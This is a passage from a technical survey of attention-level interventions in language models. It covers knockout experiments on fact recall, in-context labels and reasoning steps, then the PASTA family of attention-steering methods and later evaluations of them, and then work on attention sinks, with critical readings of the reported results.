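The knockouts support the order of steps 2 and 3, but they can't show what the subject's vector contains. To find out, Geva and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the vector and looked at which words scored highest. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling ten early MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) at the subject's position cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

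They checked step 3 by applying the same matrix to what each attention layer added at the last position. In GPT-2, the top word matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of the sentences. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked the other words. When there was a match, the word had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads had selected it from many candidates.

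Almost a third of the sentences showed no such match, so the account describes the usual route but not the only one. The first step may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token.

### Label words in a prompt with examples

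People often give a model a few solved examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", before the case they want solved. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that information about the examples gathers at label words like "Positive" in the early layers, then moves to the last position in later ones.

They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks, with one example per class and 1,000 test texts from each task. They stopped the label words from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, in five layers at a time. This changed the output considerably in the first five layers but hardly at all in the last five. Isolating random other words also changed almost nothing.

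In this experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded how often the model kept its original label and how many of its five most probable next words stayed the same. They didn't measure accuracy. The unedited models were right only 52% and 57% of the time on average, so some of the changed labels may have been corrections.

One case in the paper suggests that isolation did more than hide the content of the examples in the prompt. For a news text, GPT2-XL's most probable next words were normally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the label words isolated in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The label counted as unchanged because "World" was still the most probable of the four labels, but the model no longer seemed to be predicting a news category.

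Wang and colleagues' edit also differs from a standard knockout because they set the weights to zero after the softmax and describe no renormalisation. An isolated label word would then keep only its attention weight on itself, and the head's output would shrink. The random words were edited the same way, so comparing them with the label words is still useful, but a knockout with renormalisation might give effects of a different size.

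A second experiment measured the model's accuracy when it received the stored vectors of only some words in the examples. These words always included format words such as "Review:". The table gives the average accuracy over the four tasks, in percent.

| What the model received | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| The full examples | 51.90 | 56.82 |
| Vectors of label and format words | 45.04 | 55.59 |
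| Vectors of random and format words | 39.96 | 31.51 |
| The best of 20 random choices | 41.72 | 52.34 |

In GPT-J, the label and format words carried nearly all the information the model needed. But the best random set of words came within about three points of them, so other words can hold much of the same information. The comparison favors the random words, because Wang and colleagues picked the random set that agreed best with the original model.

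They also learned a factor for each label, head and layer, and used it to scale the last position's attention weights on the label words. GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose from 51.90% to 68.64%. Learning the factors took four extra labelled examples per class, and adding those examples to the prompt instead lowered the average to 46.87%. Attention to the label words can clearly change the answer. The gain is weaker evidence of how the unedited model uses its examples, because the learned factors may simply correct a general preference for one label.

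### Blocking a sentence of the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write a long series of steps before they answer, and each step can draw on any earlier one. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to one sentence at a time to find out which steps depend on which. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and 20 of its solutions to difficult mathematics problems, 10 correct and 10 wrong. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

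They kept the text of a solution fixed and stopped every later token from attending to a chosen sentence, in all layers and heads. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. They measured the blocked sentence's effect on a later sentence by averaging the logarithm of the KL divergence over the later sentence's tokens.

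In one solution, the model calculates how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four to get 20. It then writes a sentence expressing doubt, converts the number to decimal, gets 19, points out the conflict, and explains that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention to the sentence expressing doubt strongly affected the sentence that restated the answer as 19 and the one that explained the conflict.

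The links make sense, but shared wording might partly explain them. The doubting sentence already mentions a possible "leading zero", and the explanation includes the phrase "leading zeros are not counted". Blocking attention to the doubting sentence would make those words in the explanation harder to predict, even if the model could have reached the same conclusion without it.

As a check, Bogdan and colleagues had the model rewrite its solutions 100 times from each sentence onwards and measured how the later text changed when that sentence was different. The results agreed only weakly with those from blocking, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is to be expected, because rewriting lets a changed sentence alter everything after it, whereas blocking keeps the later words fixed. In the binary example, rewriting singled out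 the sentence that proposed converting to decimal. Once the model has begun the conversion, it can continue without attending to that proposal.

Bogdan and colleagues point out that a reasoning step may have several sufficient causes. In one example, the decimal value 419,430 appears in two consecutive sentences, so a model that can't attend to one sentence may still get the number from the other. They also warn that blocking attention gives the model an input unlike any in its training data.

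Dalton applied the method to addition in 2026, where the correct intermediate steps are known. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model that writes out its steps but isn't the long-reasoning version of Olmo. The first stage trains on example answers, the second on preferences between answers, and the third on rewards for answers that a program can check. Dalton scored each short span $i$ of the written reasoning by

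$$\text{importance}(i) = \max\Big(\max_{j>i} \text{KL}(i \to j),\; \text{KL}(i \to \text{answer})\Big)$$

where each KL is an average over the tokens of a later span $j$ or of the answer.

A span scores high if the model's predictions change when it can't attend to that span, though, as Dalton notes, the answer doesn't have to get worse. Spans that used a carried digit scored higher after the second and third stages than after the first, while spans that only repeated the problem or set out its format scored low throughout. After the second stage, the model was about as sensitive to carries as the final model, but written reasoning improved accuracy significantly only after the third stage, by 6.2 points.

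The inner maximum also favours early spans, because they have more later spans that might show a large effect by chance. *OBC-Prune* (2026), a method for removing parameters from reasoning models, uses the same kind of blocking to weight sentences, but subtracts a term to correct for early sentences being able to influence more tokens.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead change many combinations of a solution's steps and fit a causal model to the probabilities of the later steps, without access to the attention weights. On four reasoning models and five datasets, the method's rankings of steps predicted the models' behaviour better than the alternatives tested. The method can therefore rank steps in models whose attention outsiders can't edit, if those models report probabilities, but it doesn't show how a step's influence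 travels inside the model.

### How many layers to block

Blocking attention in a single layer can miss a route that the model uses in several layers. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the relation words in one layer of GPT-2, the answer's probability barely changed. It fell further when they blocked wider windows of up to 21 layers, and blocking the relation words still mattered in earlier layers than blocking the subject. Wider windows cover more of a route, but they make it harder to tell which layers it runs through and disturb more of the model.

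*VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, compares the effects of blocking attention in narrower and wider windows of layers. If blocking a connection in all layers ruins the output but blocking it in any one narrow window does little harm, the information probably travels through many layers. A large drop in performance from blocking it in one narrow window suggests a bottleneck in those layers.

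*Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes another design, for a 32-layer Llama model that reads a whole text from one compressed vector. The experimenters block attention to that vector in a single layer, in every layer from the first to a chosen one, or in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Blocking from both ends helps to separate layers where the model depends on this attention from layers where it already has the information it needs from the vector.

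Drops in log probability are also hard to compare between models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in the answer's log probability by the size of the original log probability. A drop of 0.2 is then a 200% change for a model that started at −0.1, but a 20% change for one that started at −1.0. The more confident model looks far more dependent on the blocked text, even though both drops are the same size.

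### Indirect routes

Geva and colleagues blocked attention only from the last position. The words between the subject and the last position could still attend to the subject, and the last position could attend to them. Information could also have reached the last position directly in layers before the blocked ones, which they list as a limitation. A small drop in the prediction's probability therefore doesn't show that the subject was unimportant, though a large drop still shows that the direct connection mattered.

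Bogdan and colleagues blocked more routes for information by stopping every later token from attending to a chosen sentence in every layer. The vectors of later sentences then contain nothing read from that sentence. However, the words of those later sentences stay the same, and the model wrote them when it could still attend to the blocked sentence. If a later step repeats a result from the blocked sentence, the model can still read the result in that step.

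The same problem arises when someone wants a model to answer from its written reasoning alone. *CASE* (2026), a training method with that aim, blocks the answer from attending to the instruction. This removes the direct path, but *CASE* acknowledges that the vectors of the reasoning tokens still hold information about the instruction.

Several routes can also substitute for one another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that reasons in a series of six vectors instead of words. Blocking the answer position from attending to all six vectors and the two markers around them reduced accuracy to 3.8%. The experimenters then left one of the eight positions open at a time to see which could supply the answer. Blocking one at a time is a poor test of such a model, because the answer position can read the same information elsewhere. Self-repair causes a similar problem,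 because other heads can take over the work of a head that has been removed.

### Separating a route from general damage

A drop in performance after a knockout doesn't by itself show that the blocked words supplied the answer, because any large enough edit will make a model worse. Blocking the first token is especially risky, since many heads give it most of their attention even when it carries little information. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8, that token has a value of 0.1, and the other values average 1. The head's output is 0.28. Blocking the first token raises the output to 1 after renormalisation, so the head adds more than three times as much to the residual stream.

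Geva and colleagues found signs of this. When they repeated their experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The peaks for the relation and the subject still came in different layers, so their account of the order still holds, but the original figures overstate how much the answer depended on those words.

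*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks a token from attending to anything except itself and the first token, so that the model keeps working in a fairly normal range.

Another control is to block an unrelated span of the same size. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, which examines why models that read images and text answer worse when the question comes before the image. In all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, they blocked attention from the answer position to the question, the image, or random text. The table gives the change in accuracy on 250 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Without blocking, accuracy was 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with the image first.

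| Blocked text or image | Question first | Image first |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same size | +0.004 | −0.008 |

The random text alone would be a fairly weak control. By the formula above, a knockout's effect grows with the attention mass it removes, and random words may have had little. A span with the same attention mass as the chosen words would be a stricter comparison.

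The contrast between the two orders is more convincing. Blocking the question or the image hurt performance only when the blocked input came second. If blocking caused general damage, performance should have dropped in both orders. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the losses are small because other tokens have already attended to the question and can pass on its content, so the experiment measures only the effect of the answer position's direct attention.

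When blocking attention corrects wrong answers, the effect is also hard to explain as damage to the model. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies errors caused by distracting, irrelevant images and counts how many disappear when attention to those images is blocked. Any edit will turn some wrong answers right by chance, so this count too needs a comparison with blocking something harmless.

If an experimenter tries many heads and reports the ones with the largest effects, some of those effects will be luck. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) guards against this in a study of models that receive an empty section where their reasoning would normally go. For the knockouts, the experimenters chose the heads that attended most to the empty section, without looking at what blocking them did. They also ranked individual heads by how much replacing part of each head's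 computation changed the result on 30 texts, then measured the top ten again on 60 others. The largest effects in the three models were 44%, 37% and 54% on the first 30 texts, and 44%, 37% and 56% on the new ones. But the effects of all the individual heads added up to 250% in the largest model and −40% in the smallest, so a head's percentage can't be read as its share of a total.

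## Steering selected heads towards text the user marks

Writers can use bold type to make readers notice a phrase, but a language model receives plain text. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed an equivalent for models called PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach). The user marks part of the prompt, such as the final instruction, and PASTA strengthens the connections to that text to try to improve the output, whereas a knockout cuts a connection.

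### Scaling down the rest of the prompt

Let $G$ be the set of marked tokens, which needn't be next to each other. In each selected head, PASTA replaces the attention weights $a_{ij}$ with

$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in G \\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin G} a_{ij}$$

Here $C_i$ is the row's new total. With α = 0.01, a marked span's attention mass rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.109, or about 0.92. A span that starts at 0.01 rises to about 0.50.

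Multiplying the marked weights by 100 would give the same result, but scaling down the others can be more numerically stable. Zhang and colleagues decided against adding a constant to the marked weights because this can make them almost equal. For example, adding 1 to weights of 0.06 and 0.02 gives 1.06 and 1.02, although the head originally gave the first token three times as much weight as the second.

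### Trying one head at a time

PASTA steers only some heads, and Zhang and colleagues chose them by trial on four tasks:

- The model reads a short biography and gives the person's occupation in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The marked span is the final instruction.
- The model rewrites a biography with "they" in place of "she" and "he". The marked span is again the instruction.
- The model reads an old fact and a new one that replaces it, for example that Kevin Garnett plays basketball and then that he plays baseball. It should complete a sentence with the new fact, which is the marked span.
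- The model reads a biography and picks the person's occupation from 28 candidates. The marked span is the first sentence, which mentions the occupation.

For each task, they steered one head at a time and recorded the model's performance on 1,000 examples. Their main model, LLaMA-7B, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so searching all 1,024 heads on four tasks takes about 4.1 million steered runs. The search needs no gradients and happens only once per model, but it is still a lot of computation for a method that involves no training. Fewer examples would probably be enough. With 200 instead of 1,000, the rate of valid JSON fell only from 95.56% to 95.04%, and the rate of correct answers from 86.83% to 84.17%.

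The search ranks the heads separately for each task. PASTA keeps the heads that are among the top $k$ in all four rankings. For LLaMA-7B, setting $k$ to 300, 400 and 500 left 25, 53 and 86 heads, respectively.

If the four rankings were unrelated, about 24 of the 1,024 heads would be in all four top-400 lists by chance, each with a probability of $(400/1024)^4$, or about 0.023. In fact, 53 were, which suggests that some heads are useful for several tasks. But three of the tasks use the same collection of biographies, so part of the agreement may come from the shared text.

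The evidence is weaker for GPT-J, the other main model, which has 448 heads. With $k$ at 350, the search left 153 heads, fewer than the roughly 167 expected by chance. At the three smaller cutoffs, the overlap was 13% to 23% larger than expected by chance.

### Results on LLaMA and GPT-J

The table gives the average scores over the four tasks, in percent. In the few-shot condition, the prompt began with three worked examples.

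| Method | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (zero-shot) | 67.29 | 44.96 |
| Asterisks around the marked span | 49.38 | 40.63 |
| Quotation marks around the marked span | 42.15 | 33.87 |
| Few-shot prompt | 73.45 | 59.65 |
| PASTA, test task left out of the head search | 85.89 | 77.80 |
| PASTA, test task included in the head search | 95.46 | 85.22 |

The paper's headline result for LLaMA-7B is an average gain of 22 points, from the few-shot score to PASTA's 95.46. That version of PASTA used 1,000 labelled examples of the test task to choose its heads, while the few-shot prompt contained three examples. For someone with a new instruction and no labelled data, the more relevant result is the 12.4-point gain from the version that chose its heads without the test task. Even that gain may be slightly optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the number of heads for each task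 by cross-validation.

Steering improved results most on the task with replaced facts. When the search for heads excluded this task, LLaMA-7B preferred the new fact in 98.82% of cases, up from 58.50% without steering. The task suits attention steering because both candidate answers are in the prompt, the marked span contains the right one, and heads that copy words need only copy from that span.

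In the JSON task, the marked instruction doesn't contain the answer. Steering GPT-J raised the share of valid JSON from 28.83% to 91.50%, but the share of outputs with the right occupation fell from 25.09% to 18.63%. With the few-shot prompt, 72.65% had the right occupation. LLaMA-7B had a milder version of this problem when the head search left out the JSON task. Valid JSON rose from 60.00% to 88.16%, while correct answers fell from 54.94% to 49.08%. This is probably because steering moved attention away from the biography, which contains the occupation. The paper claims that PASTA beats every baseline in every setting if the search includes the test task, but for GPT-J on the JSON task, this is true only of the format.

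The pronoun results also need some caution. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* later noted that an empty output got full marks on the original measure, since it contains no pronouns to change. GPT-J scored 91.62% on this task when the search for heads left the task out, but its fluency score fell to 3.00, from 5.91 with a plain prompt. The fluency score measures how varied the word sequences are. Zhang and colleagues discarded results below 3.0, so this one only just passed, and some of the outputs counted as correct may have been repetitive text rather than useful rewriting.

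The few-shot baseline was also unstable, with LLaMA-7B's pronoun scores ranging from 43.86% to 84.87% across five sets of worked examples. The best set slightly exceeded the 83.65% that PASTA scored when its heads were selected without using that task.

Even without steering, rewording the prompt so that the JSON instruction came before the biography instead of after it raised GPT-J's valid outputs from 28.8% to 63.3% and its correct answers from 25.1% to 50.3%. Steering with the new wording raised them further, to 77.5% and 68.1%.

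### How many heads to steer, and which

When Zhang and colleagues steered every head of LLaMA-7B on the JSON task, the model did worse than with no steering. They suggest that this emphasised the instruction so strongly that the model lost other information it needed. As they increased the number of selected heads, the model followed the required format more often, but eventually its answers became less accurate and its text less fluent. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

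The strength α mattered less, but the paper advises against setting it to zero because the selected heads would then completely ignore the rest of the prompt.

They also compared PASTA's usual rule with two others: using the best heads for the test task alone, and using every head that ranked near the top for any task. On GPT-J's JSON task, the task's own best heads gave correct answers 79.39% of the time, compared with 18.63% for the usual rule. The poor result above therefore came from the choice of heads, and steering towards an instruction doesn't always make a model neglect the answer. Across all four tasks, the usual rule was the worst of the three for GPT-J, scoring 85.22%, compared with 93.29% for task-specific heads and 88.21% for heads that ranked near the top for any task. For LLaMA-7B, the usual rule scored 95.46%, close to the 96.57% for task-specific heads.

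Zhang and colleagues tested whether the heads they had found in LLaMA-7B would still work after further training. They used them to steer Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained from LLaMA-7B, and concluded that a new search was unnecessary. That seems right for heads chosen specifically for JSON, which raised correct answers from 61.78% to 86.53%. But the general-purpose set lowered correct answers to 56.00% and barely changed the share of valid JSON. Vicuna also scored 95.74% on the pronoun task without steering, so training it to follow instructions had already solved much of that problem.

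### Letting the model mark the text

PASTA needs someone to mark the important text, which is a lot of work if the prompt is a long document. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, had the model do this when answering questions about a supplied passage. Their method, AutoPASTA, has three steps:

1. The model reads the question and the passage and writes out the sentence that best supports an answer.
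2. A small text-matching model finds the most similar sentence in the original passage, in case the first model copied it inaccurately.
3. The model answers the original prompt while PASTA steers its attention towards that sentence.

For questions that combine several facts, the model picks a sentence for each fact.

The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected answer. Natural Questions consists mostly of single-fact questions, and HotpotQA of questions that require combining facts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose the heads using either the dataset being tested or the other one.

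| Model and dataset | Unsteered | Heads from the same dataset | Heads from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 5.88 | 15.41 | 11.78 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 18.11 | 29.54 | 21.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.62 | 33.51 | 41.21 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 42.58 | 58.08 | 51.96 |
| Llama 3 70B, Natural Questions | 30.00 | 40.51 | 33.46 |
| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 42.63 | 50.90 | 58.32 |

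Steering helped in every row. In two rows, heads chosen on the other dataset beat those chosen on the target dataset by more than seven points. Zhang, Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads generalise well, but it also means that the search on the target dataset missed a clearly better set of heads.

Choosing the right sentences contributed less than one would expect from the method's design. In a control on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, steering towards the whole passage raised exact matches from 42.58% to 54.88%, and steering towards the chosen sentences raised them to 58.08%. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from giving the passage more weight relative to the rest of the prompt. Appending the key sentences to the prompt without steering had no benefit (42.10%).

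Exact matching rejects a right answer inside a longer sentence, so it can make an improvement look larger than it is. Asked when the Continental Congress voted to adopt the Declaration of Independence, Vicuna-7B answered in a full sentence with the date 4 July 1776. With steering, it wrote only "July 2, 1776", which matched the expected answer. Part of the gain may come from shorter answers like this one. Counting this example as a success is odd, because the passage says that Congress passed a resolution for independence on 2 July and issued the Declaration two days later.

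AutoPASTA also shortens the search for heads. It first steers all the heads in one layer at a time, then tests heads individually in only the best few layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing the heads in the best six layers takes 32 + 6 × 32 = 224 evaluations in total, instead of 1,024. On Natural Questions, steering the heads found by the shorter search gave Vicuna-7B 15.41% exact matches, compared with 14.81% for those found by the full search.

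Changing the scaling factor from 50 to 3,000 had little effect on the results. This is less surprising given that a factor of 50 already makes the selected heads attend mostly to the span. For example, it raises a span's mass from 0.10 to 0.85, while a factor of 3,000 raises it to nearly 1.

### Marking text or parts of an image

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2023) built *Prompt Highlighter* for models that read both images and text. It applies a weaker edit in every layer, so it needs no search for heads. The user selects words or draws over part of a picture. Many of these models turn each patch of a picture into a token, so the tool can treat a marked region the same way as marked text.

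In one example, the user asked why a picture of a squirrel holding a camera was funny. The model's answer mentioned the squirrel's grin when the user marked its teeth, and described the squirrel photographing another squirrel when the user marked the camera.

The tool adds $\log \beta$ to the scores of the marked tokens, usually with β = 2. This doubles the span's odds, raising a mass of 0.10 to only 0.18. The tool combines this with a second method, which runs the model on two versions of the prompt. In the second version, the vectors of the marked tokens shrink to 1% of their size, and their attention scores fall as well. The tool then computes a new score for each possible next token $x$:

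$$\gamma \log P(x \mid \text{marked}) - (\gamma - 1) \log P(x \mid \text{faded})$$

Here γ is 1.3. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.4 in the marked run and 0.1 in the faded one, while another has 0.3 in both. The marked span makes the first word more likely, so the formula raises the ratio of the first word's probability to the second's from 1.33 in the marked run to about 2.02.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested the parts separately on MME, a benchmark of questions about images, by marking the whole image. The unedited model, LLaVA-v1.5, scored 1,528.7. The comparison of two runs raised this to 1,531.1, the attention edit to 1,537.2, and both together to 1,552.5. These gains are small, at most 1.6%, and raising β to 3 or 4 reduced the combined score to about 1,536.

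Marking the whole image doesn't test whether the model follows a user's choice of region. A user study came closer to testing this, because in two of its five tasks users marked only part of the text or image. Across all five tasks, people preferred the tool's output to the ordinary output in 77.3% of 255 comparisons. For partly marked text, the figure was 70.6%.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can't give a model abilities it lacks. They asked InstructBLIP, another image model, to write a dialogue based on a picture of the couple from *Titanic*. After they marked part of the picture, the model's answer related more to that part but still wasn't a dialogue.

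### PASTA on newer models

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, which introduced the rival method SEKA, contains the most detailed later test of PASTA. The test covers three Qwen3 models and two Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It drops the JSON task because recent models solve it almost perfectly, and it scores the pronoun task more strictly, giving empty outputs zero.

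The paper compares three ways of choosing PASTA's heads. The original search took about two hours. The other two methods, which took a minute or two, select the heads whose internal vectors change most when a question makes a passage relevant. The table gives the scores of the two smallest models, in percent.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Original search | First quick method | Second quick method |
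|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, replaced facts | 45.00 | 97.16 | 83.62 | 82.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, occupations | 79.84 | 87.84 | 89.58 | 79.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, pronouns | 93.14 | 47.20 | 55.40 | 95.82 |
| Gemma-3-4B, replaced facts | 55.04 | 74.28 | 55.66 | 78.36 |
| Gemma-3-4B, occupations | 89.90 | 78.02 | 71.42 | 82.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pronouns | 41.34 | 16.09 | 67.39 | 21.89 |

None of the three methods for choosing heads is reliable across these tasks. The original search works best for replaced facts on Qwen3-4B, but it halves the same model's pronoun score. On Gemma-3-4B, all three methods make the model worse at identifying occupations.

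Even with the best of the three choices for each task, PASTA lowered the pronoun scores of the two largest models. Qwen3-14B fell from 98.42% to 90.98% and Gemma-3-12B from 93.92% to 68.47%. Both models were already good at the task, so steering could raise their scores only slightly but could lower them a lot. PASTA still worked best on replaced facts, where it improved the scores of all five models.

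The SEKA researchers had little incentive to get the most out of PASTA, a competing method, and they tuned SEKA separately for each model and task. But their main comparison reports PASTA's best result from three choices of heads, which gives it an advantage that an ordinary user wouldn't have.

Simple marks in the text also work better than they did in 2023. Asterisks alone raised Qwen3-4B's pronoun score to 95.76%, almost the same as PASTA's best result. They were much weaker for replaced facts, where the score was 57.70%.

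PASTA did poorly on long prompts. Given 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, Qwen3 models generally did worse with PASTA than without it, whether it steered towards the middle passages or all of them. On these prompts, which averaged 4,362 tokens, PASTA increased the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and memory use for a batch of ten from 28 to 51 GB, because it has to store the full table of attention weights.

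### When the model follows the instruction and gets the answer wrong

The JSON problem from 2023 reappeared when Kang and Kim (2026), developers of a rival method, tested PASTA in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. They gave a model school mathematics problems with instructions about answer format. PASTA raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 79.2% to 99.2% but lowered the share of correct solutions from 82.7% to 48.1%. A few worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well on format (98.9%) and raised correct solutions to 87.1%.

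PASTA didn't always improve compliance either. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response obeys its instructions, the share of prompts for which the model obeyed every instruction fell from 73.5% to 66.7%. A second version of PASTA in the same comparison raised that share to 76.5%, but its mathematics score was still only 62.7%.

Kang and Kim call this oversteering. They point out that a fixed steering strength can't adapt as the model writes. A format instruction matters at the start of an answer and perhaps at the end, but in between the model has to attend to the problem and its own working. Their method compares the steered and unsteered predictions at every token and weakens the edit when the unsteered model gives the steered choice too low a probability.

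*AI Steerability 360* (2026), which presents a software toolkit that includes PASTA, also found that raising the strength beyond a certain point made Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produce worse text and follow the instruction less well.

Some later work changes which text is marked as the model proceeds. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) has a model plan its reasoning and then steers attention towards different parts of the text at different stages. The method beat other ways of prompting a model to reason, whether it used PASTA or another steering method.

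### Cheaper ways to choose heads

Searching for heads to steer is not fully reliable, whether the search uses other tasks or the same task, so several researchers have looked for a direct sign that a head is worth steering. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a paper on conflicting instructions, ranks heads by their direct effect on the next token's logit. Steering a random half of the heads worked much worse than steering the selected ones and made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads the method rejected worked even worse, and in some settings it was worse than not steering at all.

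That is good evidence that the choice of heads matters and that direct effects are informative. But ranking heads by direct effect misses those that act through later layers, like GPT-2's S-Inhibition Heads, so the paper also tests a gradient-based ranking that includes these indirect effects.

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) uses the attention weights themselves. On a small set of examples, it records each head's attention when the model is about to write its first token, and gives head $h$ the score

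$$g_h = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_k a_h(k)\, p_x(k) \Big]$$

where $a_h(k)$ is the head's weight on prompt token $k$, and $p_x(k)$ is larger for tokens that are relevant to the task. The method steers the highest-scoring heads in each layer. It needs only one ordinary run per example, because a single run gives the attention weights of every head. PASTA's search needs a separate run for each head.

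The saving is large, but the score measures where a head attends, not what it copies. The heads with the highest scores also have the least attention left to gain. PASTA's setting raises the span's share of a head's attention from 0.50 to 0.99, a gain of 0.49, but raises a share of 0.10 to 0.92, a gain of 0.82. The rule may still work if heads that normally attend to the relevant text also copy something useful from it.

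InstABoost and SpotLight, the method of *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), avoid the choice by steering every head.

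## Correcting attention to first tokens and to the middle of long inputs

Even without steering, many attention heads in language models give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Many models also use information in the middle of a long input less well than information near its beginning or end. Several methods try to correct these tendencies directly. Unlike PASTA, they don't require anyone to mark text.

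### What breaks without the first tokens

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied attention to first tokens while trying to keep a model running on an endless conversation. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the text. To limit this growth, they tried keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. They tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

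| What the model kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent tokens | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 tokens and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks at the start and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the book's real first tokens, so the meaning of the first tokens hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

Much of the damage probably comes from the softmax, which redistributes the missing tokens' weight among the remaining tokens, as it does when the first token is knocked out. The head's output can then become much larger than usual. The damage is much smaller in some models than in others. On a longer text, perplexity without the first tokens was 460.29 for MPT-7B, but 17.90 for Falcon-7B and 21.62 for Pythia-12B. Restoring four of the first tokens brought it to between 12 and 15 for all three.

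Models that kept their sinks ran steadily over 4 million tokens, though they still couldn't use text that had left the memory.

### Why sinks form

The main explanation for the heavy attention to first tokens is that a head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it. Every later token can attend to the first one, so training can easily lead heads to put unneeded attention there. The first token's value vector is also near zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out, so the attention it receives adds little to the head's output.

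*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this account with an experiment that replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and doesn't force the weights in a row to sum to one. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

A related experiment by Xiao and colleagues is harder to fit in. They trained a model with 160 million parameters and an extra 1 in the softmax:

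$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

In this model, a head's attention weights can sum to less than 1. The model still relied on its first tokens, with a perplexity of 29,214 without them and 18.01 with four of them. Letting the weights sum to less than 1 is therefore not enough to prevent attention sinks. Another model, trained with a special learnable token at the start of every text, needed only that token to reach 18.01. Without it, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.87 for an ordinary model without its first tokens.

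The softmax account also does not explain what a model gains from a sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep heads from mixing too much information between tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, regard sinks as fixed reference points for the space of vectors. Both may be right, and the mechanism may differ between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, and finds sinks in other models that lack one or another of these components.

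*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) changed the hidden states after one layer, which altered the sinks in later layers but not that layer's own attention. By contrast, methods that edit attention weights or scores correct a sink after it has formed.

### Lowering the sinks that come later

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, also found sinks later in the text. In a text of $N$ tokens, they counted a token as a sink in a given head if its average attention was more than $5/N$. The start token made up 48.2% of the sinks in Llama2-7B-chat, full stops 28.5% and line breaks 18.9%. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reported weaker sinks that arise in the middle layers of models from 11 families, and traced them to particular MLP layers.

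Yu and colleagues' method, ACT, multiplies the weights on later sinks by β = 0.4 and leaves the first token's weight alone. It shares the freed attention among the ordinary tokens in proportion to the weights they already have. If $S$ is the set of later sinks and $R$ the set of ordinary tokens, the new weight of an ordinary token $t$ is

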